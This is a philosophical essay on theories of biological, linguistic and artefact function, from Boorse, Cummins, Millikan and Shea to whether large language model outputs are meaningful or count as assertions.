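Hausman thinks that Schwartz's criticism of Boorse depends on a misreading. As he understands the theory, the median sets the level of adequate functioning, and a part is pathological if it works significantly worse than that, however many others do so too. No fixed fraction, such as the lowest 2%, has to count as pathological, so if nobody is much below the median, nobody is ill. This reading avoids misclassifying healthy young men as ill. It also allows 30% of a breed to have bad hips, though it would fail if 60% did, because the median hip would then be bad. Hausman therefore departs from Boorse by letting some standards override the median. Teeth without decay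 set the standard for teeth if people can readily have them, even if few do. Severe diarrhoea is pathological however common it is, because it threatens the body's goals when better functioning is achievable.

Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, goes further and removes statistics from the definition of dysfunction altogether. Surveys of patients help us discover where the line between function and dysfunction is, but they don't determine it. Parts of the body work together in systems, and each part has to produce enough of its effect for the next system to work. The heart of a resting adult pumps about five litres of blood a minute. A heart that pumps too little to maintain the organs that depend on it is dysfunctional, whether this is true of one man in a hundred or half of them.

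This seems the most promising answer, and historical theorists can use it too. Hearts exist because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by moving enough blood to keep other organs working, so a heart that no longer moves enough is failing to do what explains why hearts exist. The fluid collecting in Mr Smith's lungs shows that his heart is failing in this way, without a survey of other men or a table of variants.

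Judging a heart by the systems it supports doesn't give a precise figure because, as Schramme admits, those systems also work to varying degrees. We therefore have to decide which performance to take as the baseline. Pumping five litres of blood a minute is enough for a man sitting in a chair but not for one running upstairs. Boorse could ask what most men of 70 manage, and a historical theorist could ask which activities mattered to the survival of earlier people. They might set different standards for running upstairs, but a heart with an ejection fraction of 20% would fail both.

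## Function as present capacity or reliable performance

Schramme judges a heart by whether it moves enough blood for the organs that depend on it. We can explain how one organ supports another without knowing anything about earlier hearts, and Robert Cummins built a theory of functions on explanations of this kind. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), he argues that an organ's function explains what the larger system can do, and that other philosophers were wrong to assume it explains why the organ is there.

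### Parts and the systems they serve

An assembly line can make a complicated product because each worker can do one simple task and the tasks follow one another in the right order. A worker can also whistle and tell jokes, but their function on the line is the task we mention when we explain how the line makes the product. Cummins generalises from such cases. In a system *s*, a part *x* has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of how *s* is able to do G, if and only if:

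1. *x* is capable of doing F in *s*.
2. The analysis appropriately and adequately explains the system's ability to do G, partly by appeal to this capacity of *x*.

For example, *x* could be the heart, *s* the circulatory system, F pumping, and G carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body.

Someone could also analyse the circulatory system's ability to make a throbbing noise at different speeds. The heart contributes by beating at different rates, so the definition seems to make noise-making one of the heart's functions. Cummins answers that some analyses explain more than others. An analysis is most useful when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity it explains and different in kind from it, and when the parts have a complex organisation. Explaining a large noise by smaller noises is weak in all three respects. He admits that this makes talk of functions a matter of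 degree.

This answer excludes the heart's thumping for the wrong reason. Biologists can give a sophisticated analysis of how a tumour attracts new blood vessels and spreads, but few would conclude that the function of the tumour's parts is to spread it.

The theory does better with flight. Suppose that pigeons lived where they had no serious predators, plenty of food and no need to migrate, so that flying only wasted their energy. Cummins says that their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly. An anatomist would still want to know how pigeons fly, and the explanation would include their wings. On Schwartz's rule, the wings would lose this function once flying had gone long enough without helping the birds.

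Cummins also used an example from single-celled organisms to argue that functions don't explain why parts are there. In fresh water, many of these organisms take in too much water, and a structure called the contractile vacuole pumps it out. Some marine species have the vacuole too, although they tend to lose water instead. Cummins thinks the vacuole is almost certainly there for the same reason in both groups, so pumping out excess water can't be that reason. But the two groups could share an ancestor and still have had different histories of selection since. In *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, McClamrock (1993) finds Cummins's criticism of earlier theories convincing but rejects his claim that history is irrelevant. McClamrock suggests adding a historical constraint to functional analysis.

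A heart that can't pump fails Cummins's first condition, so on his definition pumping is not its function. He allows in a footnote that we might properly say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't prevent any. But there he means what the device's designer intended, and he sets designers' intentions aside because they play no part in the scientific study of brains and organisms.

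Millikan argues that a system described purely in Cummins's way can't malfunction. Cummins's functions are dispositions, and a disposition always shows itself when its conditions are met. If a part does nothing in those conditions, it lacks the disposition. Someone also has to choose what to analyse. A washing machine cleans clothes, but it also warms the room and rattles the dishes. We can't tell from examining the machine which of these effects to explain, or whether a change inside it is damage or part of its operation.

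### How strong a tendency must be

In 1976 Wright proposed a formula for behaviour that has a goal. According to the formula, which Millikan quotes, a creature does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A cat that wants to go out scratches at the door, mews when someone walks past and jumps at the handle. All of these tend to get the door opened, and the cat does little else. Wright thinks that when what a creature is disposed to do matches what tends to bring about a goal in this way, we are entitled to say that it acts as it does because doing so tends to bring about that goal.

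Millikan objects that there is no principled way to say how close the match must be or how strong the tendency. Wright began with behaviour that succeeds and then loosened "does bring about" to "tends to bring about" to include failures, which makes behaviour that usually fails look like a borderline case of purposive behaviour. Yet someone who buys a lottery ticket to get rich is acting entirely for that purpose, however poor the odds. Wright can partly answer this, because he lets "tends to" stand for a family of phrases that includes "is required to bring about", and a ticket is required to win the lottery. But this doesn't cover a gambler who rubs a coin to make his horse win. Millikan notes that Wright later seems to need a still looser phrase to cover behaviour that someone might easily mistake for something that would work.

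Her own definition sets no minimum success rate. It does have borderline cases, but she says these arise when the mechanism that produced an item partly failed, never because the item itself fails to perform. A misshapen lump on the forehead may be a borderline eye, but a well-formed sperm that never reaches an egg clearly has a function.

So the charge of arbitrariness also applies to her account, since she doesn't say how badly the production can go before the product has no function. Wright could add that his formula also has clear cases on either side of the vague ones. The stronger part of her objection is that he puts the vagueness in the wrong place. On his account a purpose becomes more doubtful as success becomes rarer, and the lottery ticket is a counterexample.

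A defender of present capacity could avoid thresholds by requiring only that an item raise the probability of an effect, much as Hausman does for Boorse. A sperm and a lottery ticket would both meet this requirement, but a heart that can't pump still wouldn't, because it doesn't raise the probability that blood will circulate.

### Propensities to survive

In 1987, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a forward-looking account of functions, the propensity theory. Roughly, a trait has a function when one of its effects improves the creature's prospects of surviving in its natural habitat. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a hedgehog's spines can have the function of protecting it even if nothing ever attacks it.

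The propensity theory gives functions to useful new traits. The first dark moth in a sooty wood had a better chance of escaping birds than its pale relatives, so on this theory its dark wings already had the function of hiding it. On Millikan's definition, the wings had no such function until they had helped to produce copies. Many people will prefer the propensity theory's answer.

Two of Cummins's examples cause trouble for any theory that links functions to survival. Some salmon die from breeding, although their sex organs have worked properly. A propensity theorist can handle this by counting reproduction as well as survival. The second example is harder to handle, because adrenalin speeds up the metabolism of overweight people and so helps to remove harmful fat, but this isn't a function of secreting adrenalin. The theorist could say that being overweight is not part of the natural human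 condition, but would then need to know which conditions are natural, and the obvious way to find out is to look at how people lived in the past.

A heart that can't pump gives its owner no better prospect of survival, so the theory doesn't explain why its function is to pump. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) describes a different forward-looking theory, proposed by Bence Nanay. On this theory, a trait has the function of doing F if and only if its doing F *would* contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. The diseased heart meets this condition, because its owner would do better if it pumped.

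But many things that are not functions do too. People would do better if the appendix made vitamin C, but that is not its function. To exclude such cases, Nanay lets the truth of these "would" statements depend partly on what we are trying to explain. Hundertmark points out that this is awkward for someone who wants to use functions to explain the mind, because an interest in explaining something is itself a mental state.

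Future benefits also can't explain why a trait exists now. If a trait exists because it improves survival, it must have improved survival in the past, so the explanation is historical.

### The creature from the swamp

Theories of present capacity are at their most persuasive when there is no history at all. The best-known case of an accidental double comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by pure chance, a creature that matched him atom for atom. Philosophers call the creature Swampman and use him to argue as follows:

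1. Davidson's heart is for pumping blood.
2. If one heart is for pumping, then so is an exact duplicate that does the same work in the same kind of body.
3. So Swampman's heart is for pumping, although it has no history.
4. So having a function doesn't require a history.

Millikan rejects the second premise because she thinks a double's heart resembles a real heart the way fool's gold resembles gold. She adds that no standard applies to Swampman's organs, so none of them could be defective, even if his heart stopped a minute after the lightning created him.

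Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Hundertmark, who defends the historical approach, calls Swampman by far the "scariest" threat to historical theories of mental content. He lists Fodor, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson among the critics.

One reason to reject Millikan's reply is that a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by its composition, whereas no test on Swampman's heart could distinguish it from Davidson's. Millikan prefers a comparison with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a liquid called XYZ seems exactly like water. But XYZ also differs from water in composition, while the two hearts differ only in where they came from.

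Some kinds of thing depend on origin alone. A perfect counterfeit banknote, for example, isn't money. So Millikan's position is not absurd, but she has to persuade us that a heart is more like a banknote than like a piece of gold, which is gold whatever its origin. Her best argument is that the historical definition explains how a broken heart can still be for pumping, which is hard to explain with theories of present capacity.

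Swampman also seems to need medical care as much as anyone, and a surgeon would be right to remove a clot that blocked one of his arteries. Millikan could agree, since the surgeon only has to know that Swampman will otherwise die. It is much harder to deny that Swampman has a mind than to deny that his heart has a function. He would say he was thirsty and reach for a glass of water, but a historical theory of thought implies that he believes nothing about the glass. Davidson himself accepted that his double would have no thoughts and would mean nothing by its words. Someone who finds that incredible could still accept a historical theory of the heart's function.

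### Hundertmark's dilemma

Several philosophers have tried to develop theories of mental representation that apply to Swampman. In teleosemantic theories, what a mental state represents depends on functions, and most of these theories base functions on history. Hundertmark argues that the ahistorical versions face a dilemma, and focuses on two of them.

Timothy Schroeder's theory bases functions on regulation, as when the body keeps its temperature steady. A regulating system detects its current state, feeds this information back and corrects any departure from a goal state. On this theory, a state in a toad's brain represents prey if some system regulates that state so that it occurs when prey is present.

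Nanay's theory covers states that directly guide action. To pick up a cup, you have to represent its position, size and weight. On his theory, a state represents these properties if carrying information about them would contribute to your fitness.

Hundertmark points out that Schroeder's and Nanay's theories both rely on dispositions. Schroeder's theory requires a system disposed to correct a representation that doesn't match the world. Nanay's requires one disposed to raise the organism's fitness when the representation carries the right information. Both theorists must therefore say when the system has to behave this way.

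Suppose only the organism's actual body and surroundings count. In complete darkness, the visual system can't correct its states to match what is in front of the eyes, so on Schroeder's theory those states represent nothing. But people can have visual images and hallucinations in the dark. Similarly, an animal with no possible mates and no relatives to help may be unable to do anything for its fitness. It would then have none of the representations that Nanay thinks distinguish actions from mere movements, although it plainly still acts.

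The theorist could instead appeal to standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because the standard conditions for solubility don't include cling film. Similarly, the theorist could say that the visual system would correct its states if there were light and the eyes were working. Hundertmark then asks what makes light and working eyes standard. He thinks the most plausible answer is that the system works as designed when it has them, and that design in living things comes from selection. The standard conditions would then depend on history, and Swampman would again represent nothing.

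The argument about actual conditions is convincing, but the one about standard conditions is less secure, because a disposition can have standard conditions that come from neither design nor selection. The temperature that matters, for example, depends on the kind of disposition. Aluminium, Hundertmark's own example, is superconductive because of how it behaves at −271.95 °C, but water isn't fragile just because it breaks when struck at that temperature. A critic of historical accounts could hope to find the standard conditions for vision in a similar way, but would have to say what they are.

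Hundertmark thinks the most promising solution is to appeal to what systems of a given type can do rather than what this particular system can do. A visual system with damaged connections could then represent things because other visual systems work. But this requires a reason to count the damaged system as the same type as the working ones. Driftwood isn't an oar just because it resembles one, and it is unclear why resemblance would be enough to classify the damaged system with the working ones.

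### Shea's task functions

The philosopher Nicholas Shea keeps some history but doesn't require evolution. He wants to know which of a system's outputs count as successes that we can explain by correct representation. His answer, at least for many central cases in cognitive science, is that they are the system's *task functions*. An output F is a task function of a system *s* if and only if it meets two conditions:

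1. **Robustness.** The system produces F in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of different external conditions that affect success.
2. **Stabilisation or design.** Producing F has systematically contributed to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it, to the system's learned disposition to produce it, or to the survival of the organism itself. Alternatively, someone deliberately designed the system to produce F.

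One of his main examples is touching a target with a finger. In one experiment, people corrected the path of a hand movement even when the experimenters secretly moved the target during a rapid eye movement. In others, people wore goggles that shifted everything they saw by 15 degrees. They missed by nearly that much at first, but after repeated attempts they could hit the target again.

For Shea, a robust outcome must be produced in response to different kinds of input. A sensor that responds to 20 °C will probably also respond to 19.5 °C, but Shea counts these as the same kind of input. If the sensor also responds to increasing light, it responds to two kinds. The system must also be sensitive to its inputs. A ball that shook constantly would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but reaching the bottom wouldn't count as a robust outcome, because the ball would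 shake in the same way whatever happened around it.

Something can succeed robustly without succeeding often. Shea's example is a plant that scatters its seeds in all directions when seasonal cues are right. It can get a seed into a gap in the forest wherever the gap is, although most of its seeds may land somewhere useless. The same reasoning could apply to an ejaculate, which can deliver a sperm to an egg in varied conditions. Whether it applies to a single sperm is less clear, so Shea's condition may favour Boorse's choice of unit over Millikan's.

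The condition of stabilisation is narrower than Wright's original formula for functions. It excludes the break in Boorse's gas hose, because the hose isn't an organism, doesn't learn and has no evolutionary history. It includes the tumbling of the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight until it detects a rising level of certain harmful chemicals, then tumbles into a random direction. This often takes it away from danger, so its past tumbles help to explain why it survives to tumble again.

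Shea explains why capacity alone isn't enough by imagining two swamp monkeys that reach reliably, one for any grape it sees and the other 15 degrees to the right of the grape. When lightning first creates them, nothing makes one monkey's reaching correct and the other's mistaken. But after a while, the first monkey has eaten some grapes, which has helped to keep it alive and reinforced its way of reaching, so if a disturbance now makes it miss, it has failed.

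So Swampman starts with no task functions but soon acquires some. This seems better than saying that he could live for fifty years, learn to cook and still never get anything right or wrong. Landau and Keren (2026) use Shea's answer in *The Concept of Representation in ML* to argue that large language models need not have evolved in order to represent things.

Shea requires robustness because he wants to identify cases where talk of representation improves an explanation. In a rifle, pulling the trigger moves the firing pin, which leads to a shot. We could say that the pin represents the finger's movement, but this would add nothing to a description of the mechanism. A squirrel trying to reach a bird feeder may go along a branch, lose its balance, recover and try another way. Describing all of this as getting to the nuts reveals a pattern that would be hard to see in a list of its movements.

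For this reason, his theory competes with Millikan's less directly than it might seem. He says he isn't analysing biological function, and his task functions belong to whole systems, not to parts such as hearts. He notes her definition doesn't require robustness, though her main examples seem to have it. Honeybees, for instance, reach distant flowers despite obstacles and changes in the wind. If robustness matters only to representation, Millikan can leave it out of her account of hearts.

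Millikan's question about thresholds applies to Shea too, since he has to say how wide a range of inputs and conditions is enough. He accepts that robustness comes in degrees and says that a more robust outcome usually has more explanatory value. This is reasonable for a term meant to improve explanations, but less so as an account of purpose, because an attempt can be wholehearted even if it could succeed in only one situation.

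Items that can't perform their function are also a difficulty. Shea says that a system can keep a task function it can no longer perform, but his definition requires that the system *produces* the outcome robustly. A monkey with a paralysed arm doesn't reach grapes under any conditions. The two statements are consistent if the robustness belongs to the monkey's lineage, which Shea's definition allows, or if it is enough that the monkey reached grapes robustly before the injury. On either reading, we can say the paralysed monkey has failed because of what it or its lineage did in the past.

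### Reliable belief

The philosopher Peter Graham argues in his theory of knowledge that some of our ways of forming beliefs, such as vision, persist because they reliably produced true beliefs in the past, and so have the function of producing true beliefs reliably. Normal conditions are those in which a process acquired this function, so such a process is reliable when it is working normally in normal conditions. If a scientist secretly fed false images to your brain, your vision could be working normally and still mislead you, because the conditions would not be normal.

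The conclusion follows only if the function is to produce true beliefs reliably, rather than just to produce true beliefs. If Nesse's impala believed that a lion was near whenever it heard a noise, selection could favour this way of forming beliefs even if few of them were true. Graham therefore needs evidence that selection or learning favoured reliability in each process he discusses. The case for vision is good, since an animal that jumps between branches is unlikely to survive if it is wrong about most of them.

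We would also learn very little from the conclusion if normal conditions included everything that explained a past success. Even a sperm reliably reaches an egg when its path is clear, the egg is close and no other sperm gets there first. An informative claim about vision needs conditions that don't already include success, such as daylight and an unobstructed view.

### How a part works and why it is there

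Cummins's functions help explain how blood reaches the brain, and historical functions help explain why animals have hearts. To predict which moths will spread, a biologist needs to know their present prospects, which the propensity theory describes. A single heart can have all three kinds of function.

In *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) add the question of whether an organism is acting effectively in its present surroundings. A broody hen will try to hatch a golf ball. None of her organs is damaged, so she isn't malfunctioning, but she is making a mistake. A frog that jumps too late for an insect also makes a mistake, though it can learn to do better and the hen apparently can't. Oderberg and colleagues think a historical theory of functions can be compatible with theirs if both sides recognise that they are asking different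 questions. They define a malfunction as damage, disease or breakdown that leaves a part unable to perform its function, "however its function is specified". So they too need a theory of functions to say what a damaged part should be able to do.

Neander argues that Cummins's kind of explanation often needs such a theory as well. Physiologists usually explain how a normal human body works, rather than whichever body is in front of them, and Neander says that a normal system is, in the first instance, one disposed to work "as designed". She understands design in terms of natural selection, while Boorse would describe the normal body by what is typical. They would therefore still disagree even if both accepted Cummins's account of how parts contribute to a system. For example, a textbook explains how the heart keeps the blood on its two sides apart and treats a heart with a hole in the dividing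 wall as an exception, but Cummins's definition alone gives no reason to do so.

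## Words and sentences that often fail

The word "dog" makes people think of dogs only if they know English. If a lost tourist shouted it in a village where nobody does, it would still have its usual meaning. Millikan explains this by what earlier uses of the word did, just as she explains the diseased heart's function by what earlier hearts did.

Children copy words and grammatical forms, such as the imperative, from adults, and would have spoken differently if the adults had. *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* (Millikan 1998) compares speakers and hearers to a mother's nipple and her infant's mouth, which evolved to fit each other. Speakers and hearers adapt to each other through learning instead of natural selection. Speakers learn to talk in ways that get useful responses, and hearers learn to respond in ways that are useful to them.

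She calls an effect that keeps speakers using an expression and hearers responding to it a stabilising function. Roughly, imperatives have the function of getting hearers to comply, questions of getting true answers, and indicatives (ordinary statements) of producing true beliefs. Speakers don't have to know any of this. A toddler who says "More juice!" may have no concept of belief, but one function of her words is to make an adult believe that she wants juice.

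### A slip, an ignored order and a falsehood

When someone asks a colleague to be "more pacific" about a date, "pacific" has the function of "specific" because it is a poor copy of that word, even though it sounds like the name of an ocean. As *Meaning naturalised* explains, Millikan never classifies occurrences of words by how they look or sound. She treats gestures the same way. Whether a raised hand is a vote or a request to speak depends on which earlier raised hands it copies.

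Mrs Malaprop, in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, mentions an allegory on the banks of the Nile. If she meant to say "alligator" and slipped, she produced a bad copy of "alligator". If she thought "allegory" was the reptile's name, she produced a good copy of "allegory", but the function it has from the word's history conflicts with the function it has from her intention to make people think of a reptile. Millikan accepts conflicts of this kind. A slip can also start a new family if enough people copy it, as happened when English speakers turned "a napron" into "an apron".

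Suppose a father tells his son to tidy his room, and the boy ignores him, as he has all year. The father's words still have the function of getting the room tidied, because people would have stopped using imperatives if nobody had ever obeyed one. Millikan counts obedience as part of the convention, because the pattern that people copy begins with the speaker's wish and ends with the hearer's action. A hearer who complies is therefore following a convention, although the convention doesn't oblige her to comply.

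Some speakers give orders they don't want anyone to carry out. Millikan imagines a person who says "Open the door" only to make someone set off a booby trap above it. The function of the words is to get the door open, which is not what the speaker intends.

A false statement can fail even when the hearer cooperates, as when a woman believes a neighbour who tells her the chemist's is open when it is shut. Millikan sometimes describes the function of indicatives as producing belief in what the sentence expresses, and sometimes as producing true belief. On the first description, a lie that is believed performs the function. The second seems better, because hearers would not go on believing statements if the resulting beliefs were never true.

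To explain why an indicative sentence can be false, we need to know how it performs its function as well as what that function is. Like a bee's dance, an indicative performs its function only when it corresponds to the world by a fixed rule. For example, "The chemist's is open" can give someone a true belief only if the chemist's is open. Millikan holds that sentences have truth conditions because they perform their functions by corresponding to the world, not because representing things is a further function of theirs.

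### How much success a form needs

According to Millikan, a form has to perform its stabilising function only in some "critical mass of cases". She doesn't give a figure, because the proportion depends on how much speakers and hearers each gain from success and lose from failure.

The proportion of statements that must be true for a hearer to benefit from believing them can vary greatly. Suppose that a hearer gains *g* by believing a true statement and loses *l* by believing a false one, and that a proportion *t* of the statements are true. Believing them benefits the hearer on average if *tg* is greater than (1 − *t*)*l*, that is, if *t* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If a true report that a shop is open saves ten minutes and a false one wastes thirty, more than 75% of such reports must be true. If the hearer gains 1,000 units by believing a true shout of "Fire!" and loses 1 by believing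 a false one, only about one shout in a thousand must be true.

Rare successes are enough to keep sperm tails in existence, but not always enough to keep a sentence form in use. When false statements are harmful to believe, most statements have to be true or hearers will stop listening.

Speakers have a threshold too. As with the eye-blink reflex, a request that usually fails can still be worth making if asking takes little effort and success brings a large benefit. Hearers also need a reason to comply, and Millikan thinks pleasing the speaker is usually enough.

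Hearers can usually stop trusting one neighbour, or all estate agents, and go on believing other people. The indicative mood can therefore survive in a language even when hearers no longer believe whole classes of statements.

*Millikan, meaning and minimalism* questions whether the biological idea of being "selected for" something applies to language. One reason is that people often copy a word because they admire whoever uses it. "Sofa" could replace "couch" in this way, even though hearers respond to both words alike. Millikan allows that people copy many customs blindly, and that these customs may have no function. Moreover, fashion would explain why people say "sofa" rather than "couch", but not why they have kept a word for the thing at all. That presumably has a lot to do with getting others to think of sofas.

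### Lewis on convention

The American philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known alternative theory. For him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a convention is a regularity in what people do that benefits them all but could have been different, such as driving on the right in North America. He applied this to language through the ideas of truthfulness and trust. As Jackman sets out the theory, being truthful in a language means trying never to utter a sentence that is untrue in it, and being trusting means taking others to be truthful. A population has conventions of truthfulness and trust in its language if it meets six conditions:

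1. A regularity of truthfulness and trust prevails in the population.
2. Its members believe that this regularity prevails.
3. This belief gives them a good reason to conform.
4. They prefer general conformity to anything less.
5. Some other regularity could have served them in the same way.
6. All of this is common knowledge among them.

Lewis allows exceptions, such as a few lies, but he requires most people to conform most of the time. Millikan, in *Language Conventions Made Simple*, requires much less. For her, a convention is a pattern that people copy partly because of precedent, not just because it works better than the alternatives. *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law* says that for Lewis, conventions work because people generally obey them, whereas for Millikan, people obey them because they work.

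Lewis's and Millikan's theories disagree about some everyday customs. Millikan points out that wearing white for tennis is conventional in many clubs where nobody cares whether anyone does it. These players copy a precedent but have no preference for general conformity, so they have no convention on Lewis's definition. Millikan also mentions the distance at which people stand to talk, which varies between cultures and which people learn without noticing. Lewis's second and sixth conditions seem to exclude this custom. He could reply that people have unspoken expectations about distance, since they step back when someone comes too close, but it is harder to believe that they have common knowledge of the rule.

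Lewis's convention of truthfulness covers a language as a whole, so frequent falsehood within the language is a weaker objection to him than it may appear. In a market, "That's my final offer" may be false nine times in ten and still keep its usual meaning, but the traders who bluff about prices may be truthful about nearly everything else.

A community with only one signal is a better test. Suppose its members shout whenever they hear a noise that might be a lion. There is a lion one time in ten, and everyone knows these odds. If the shout means "There is a lion", the shouters aren't trying to be truthful. Lewis could interpret it as "There may be a lion", which makes them truthful almost every time. On Millikan's theory, it seems to mean that there *is* a lion, because running when they heard the shout has helped people only when there was one. Lewis's interpretation is more natural here,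 since nobody would accuse a shouter of saying something false when no lion appeared. But it depends on what the shouters know and expect, so it can't be applied to most animal signals.

### When honest signals become rare

A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers that hear it take cover. As Ryder and colleagues explain, Millikan holds that the slap represents danger because taking cover helped past beavers only when danger was present. Those beavers also needed oxygen, but the slap doesn't represent oxygen, because the time and place of slaps vary with danger and not with the air supply.

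Suppose that some beavers begin to slap their tails when there is no danger, to have the food to themselves. Suppose also that a beaver loses 1 unit by taking cover and an average of 200 by ignoring a real danger. If nine slaps in ten are true, a beaver that takes cover gains an average of 0.9 × 200 − 1 = 179 units per slap. If only one in ten is true, it still gains 19. The gain disappears when true slaps fall to one in 200. Above that rate, beavers that can't tell true slaps from false ones do better to take cover, and the slap continues to represent danger even when nearly every slap is false.

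Below that point, beavers that ignore slaps do better than those that respond. Once most beavers ignore slaps, cheating stops being useful too. If the cheats stop quickly enough, responding to slaps may become useful again. Otherwise the signal will die out, or survive for a while as a useless habit. We can ask how long the signal would keep its old function, as we did for pale moths after the soot.

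The signal could also acquire a new function. If the cheats attacked any beaver that stayed near the food, the others would gain by leaving even when there was no predator. Slapping and leaving could then persist because they prevent fights, and the slap would come to represent a threat from the slapper. False slaps alone would not change what the slap represents, because the hearers must also have a different reason to respond.

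The broken-wing display of a nesting bird has the function of leading a fox away from the nest. Foxes don't benefit from following the bird, so the display was never cooperative and has no stabilising function in Millikan's sense. Foxes presumably chase birds that look injured because some of them really are. The display therefore depends on real injuries much as lies depend on honest statements, and it would stop working if foxes met so many pretenders that they no longer benefited from chasing injured-looking birds.

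### Text from language models

A large language model learns by predicting missing words in huge quantities of text. Its output looks like English, but so would the track of an ant that happened to trace a sentence in the sand, and the track would mean nothing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, asks whether the model's output is any different. He doubts that learning to predict words is enough to make a model's internal states represent the world. He argues that its words can have meaning anyway, because anyone who uses a language relies on a system of meanings that already exists. His argument from Millikan's theory is roughly this:

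1. The meaning of a word depends on its history of copying, not on the state of mind of whoever produces it.
2. An occurrence of a word is meaningful if the word's stabilising function helps to explain why it occurs there.
3. The text on which a model trains records people using words for what those words do. In learning to predict it, the model becomes sensitive to the factors that led people to choose each word.
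4. Those factors then influence which words the model produces.
5. So the stabilising functions of words help to explain the model's output, and the output is meaningful.

The ant fails the second step of the test because only coincidence connects its track with English. Grindrod thinks a bigram model, a much simpler program that chooses each word based only on the one before it, fails too. He doubts that such a shallow analysis captures why people used the words.

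The bigram model's words seem to be copies in Millikan's sense, even if its sentences rarely make sense as a whole. It writes "States" after "United" because people have often done so, and they did so to refer to a country. If English speakers had called dogs "gogs", the model would write "gogs" too. A parrot's words may be meaningful for the same reason. Words can be meaningful even if whatever produces them doesn't understand them, as when a photocopier copies a letter. This makes Grindrod's conclusion more modest, and therefore easier to accept.

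*The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless* defends the opposite conclusion. It argues that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack them. Grindrod draws on the philosopher Emma Borg's point that a community may need intentions to establish a convention even if individual speakers don't need them to follow it.

He admits that ambiguous words are a difficulty, because a speaker's intention seems to settle whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. Millikan's treatment of raised hands suggests a partial answer. If a model writes "bank" after a sentence about cheques, the earlier uses that influenced it were mostly about money, so it has copied the word for the financial kind of bank. This doesn't help with a word like "that", which can refer to something different with each use.

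Philosophers disagree similarly about names. Steffen Koch argues that a model's names refer to people and places through chains of communication that lead back to whoever wrote the training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names* rejects this account but allows that the output can have meaning and be true because of the intentions behind the model's design. Grindrod also uses Gareth Evans's distinction between people who add to what a community knows about a named thing by dealing with it directly and people who only draw on that knowledge. A model that learns only from text is in the second group for everything it names, as everyone alive today is for Aristotle.

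Mallory (2023) proposes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, and that people treat it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. They can still learn from it, much as they learn from a scientific instrument. But if a chatbot writes that Paris is the capital of Italy, the sentence seems obviously false, and not just false within the make-believe. The historical account allows this, because the chatbot has copied a form whose function is to produce true beliefs, and this copy can't perform that function.

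### Whether a model asserts anything

A sentence can be meaningful without anyone asserting it. A phrase book may contain "My luggage has gone to Lisbon", but its publisher isn't telling anyone about any luggage. Grindrod leaves open whether language models make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements:

1. It must produce outputs that have descriptive functions.
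2. The agents with which it interacts must be able to sanction it.

The second requirement reflects Butlin and Viebahn's view that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. They conclude that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Developers often train a model further, which is known as fine-tuning, and some of this training aims to make its answers correct or base them on sources. Butlin and Viebahn think a model fine-tuned in this way may produce outputs with descriptive functions, but still can't be an asserter because others can't sanction it.

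Their verdict on models without fine-tuning is mostly compatible with Grindrod's argument, which relies on indicative sentences already having the function of producing true beliefs. Millikan distinguishes the function of an expression from the function that comes from its producer. The sentence form could therefore have a descriptive function because of its history in English, even if nothing about the model gives its outputs a descriptive function of their own.

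The requirement of sanctions is harder to combine with Millikan's view. She holds that sanctions are irrelevant to whether something is a convention, and that using an indicative sentence is enough to perform at least one broad kind of speech act, telling someone that something is so. Butlin and Viebahn could accept this and say that assertion involves more than telling. A man who assures his friends that a mushroom is safe to eat takes responsibility for its safety, and they can hold it against him if it isn't safe. People can stop using a chatbot that gives bad answers, but that is hardly a sanction, since they would also stop using a faulty thermometer.

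*Chatting with Bots* takes an intermediate position and treats chatbots as "proto-assertors". Butlin and Viebahn also discuss the possibility that people use AI systems to make assertions on their own behalf. If an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund, it is natural to hold the airline to the promise, as we would if an employee had made it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* denies that treating chatbots as proxies always gives us someone responsible for what they produce. It says that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so we must either broaden our notion of responsibility or accept that chatbots don't really speak. The airline case is easy because the airline chose to have the chatbot deal with its customers. When a general-purpose chatbot calls a mushroom safe, it is much less clear who has vouched for that claim, since the developer may never have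 considered it and the person who asked was relying on the answer.

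## The functions of tools, machines and software

Nobody can change what an English word is for just by deciding to, because its function depends on what speakers and hearers have done with it. The maker of a tool seems to have more authority over what it is for. If a woman bends a piece of wire to hook her keys out of a drain, the wire is for hooking out keys from then on, even if it is too short to reach them.

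Philosophers usually define an artefact as an object intentionally made for some purpose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*. This suggests that an artefact's function is whatever its maker intended. Neander accepts this for artefacts, although she thinks organs get their functions from natural selection. In her view, a designer only has to believe or hope that a thing will have an effect and select it for that purpose. But an artefact's function could also come from history. Hammers would then be for driving nails because earlier hammers drove nails and people made more of them for that reason. Or the function could come from present use, so that a hammer is for driving nails because someone drives nails with it now.

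These accounts agree about an ordinary hammer, but it can be hard to say whose intention matters. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, imagines the manager of a hammer factory who has no interest in nails and only wants to make a profit. The historical account handles this case easily, because people buy hammers to drive nails and the factory makes more because they sell. Driving nails and earning money are two functions in one series, like the heart's pumping and the supply of oxygen to the muscles.

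Some artefacts have functions that nobody intended. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity, although nobody in the group consciously intends this. If people kept making totem poles partly because of this effect, it is a function on the historical account, but not on an account based only on intentions.

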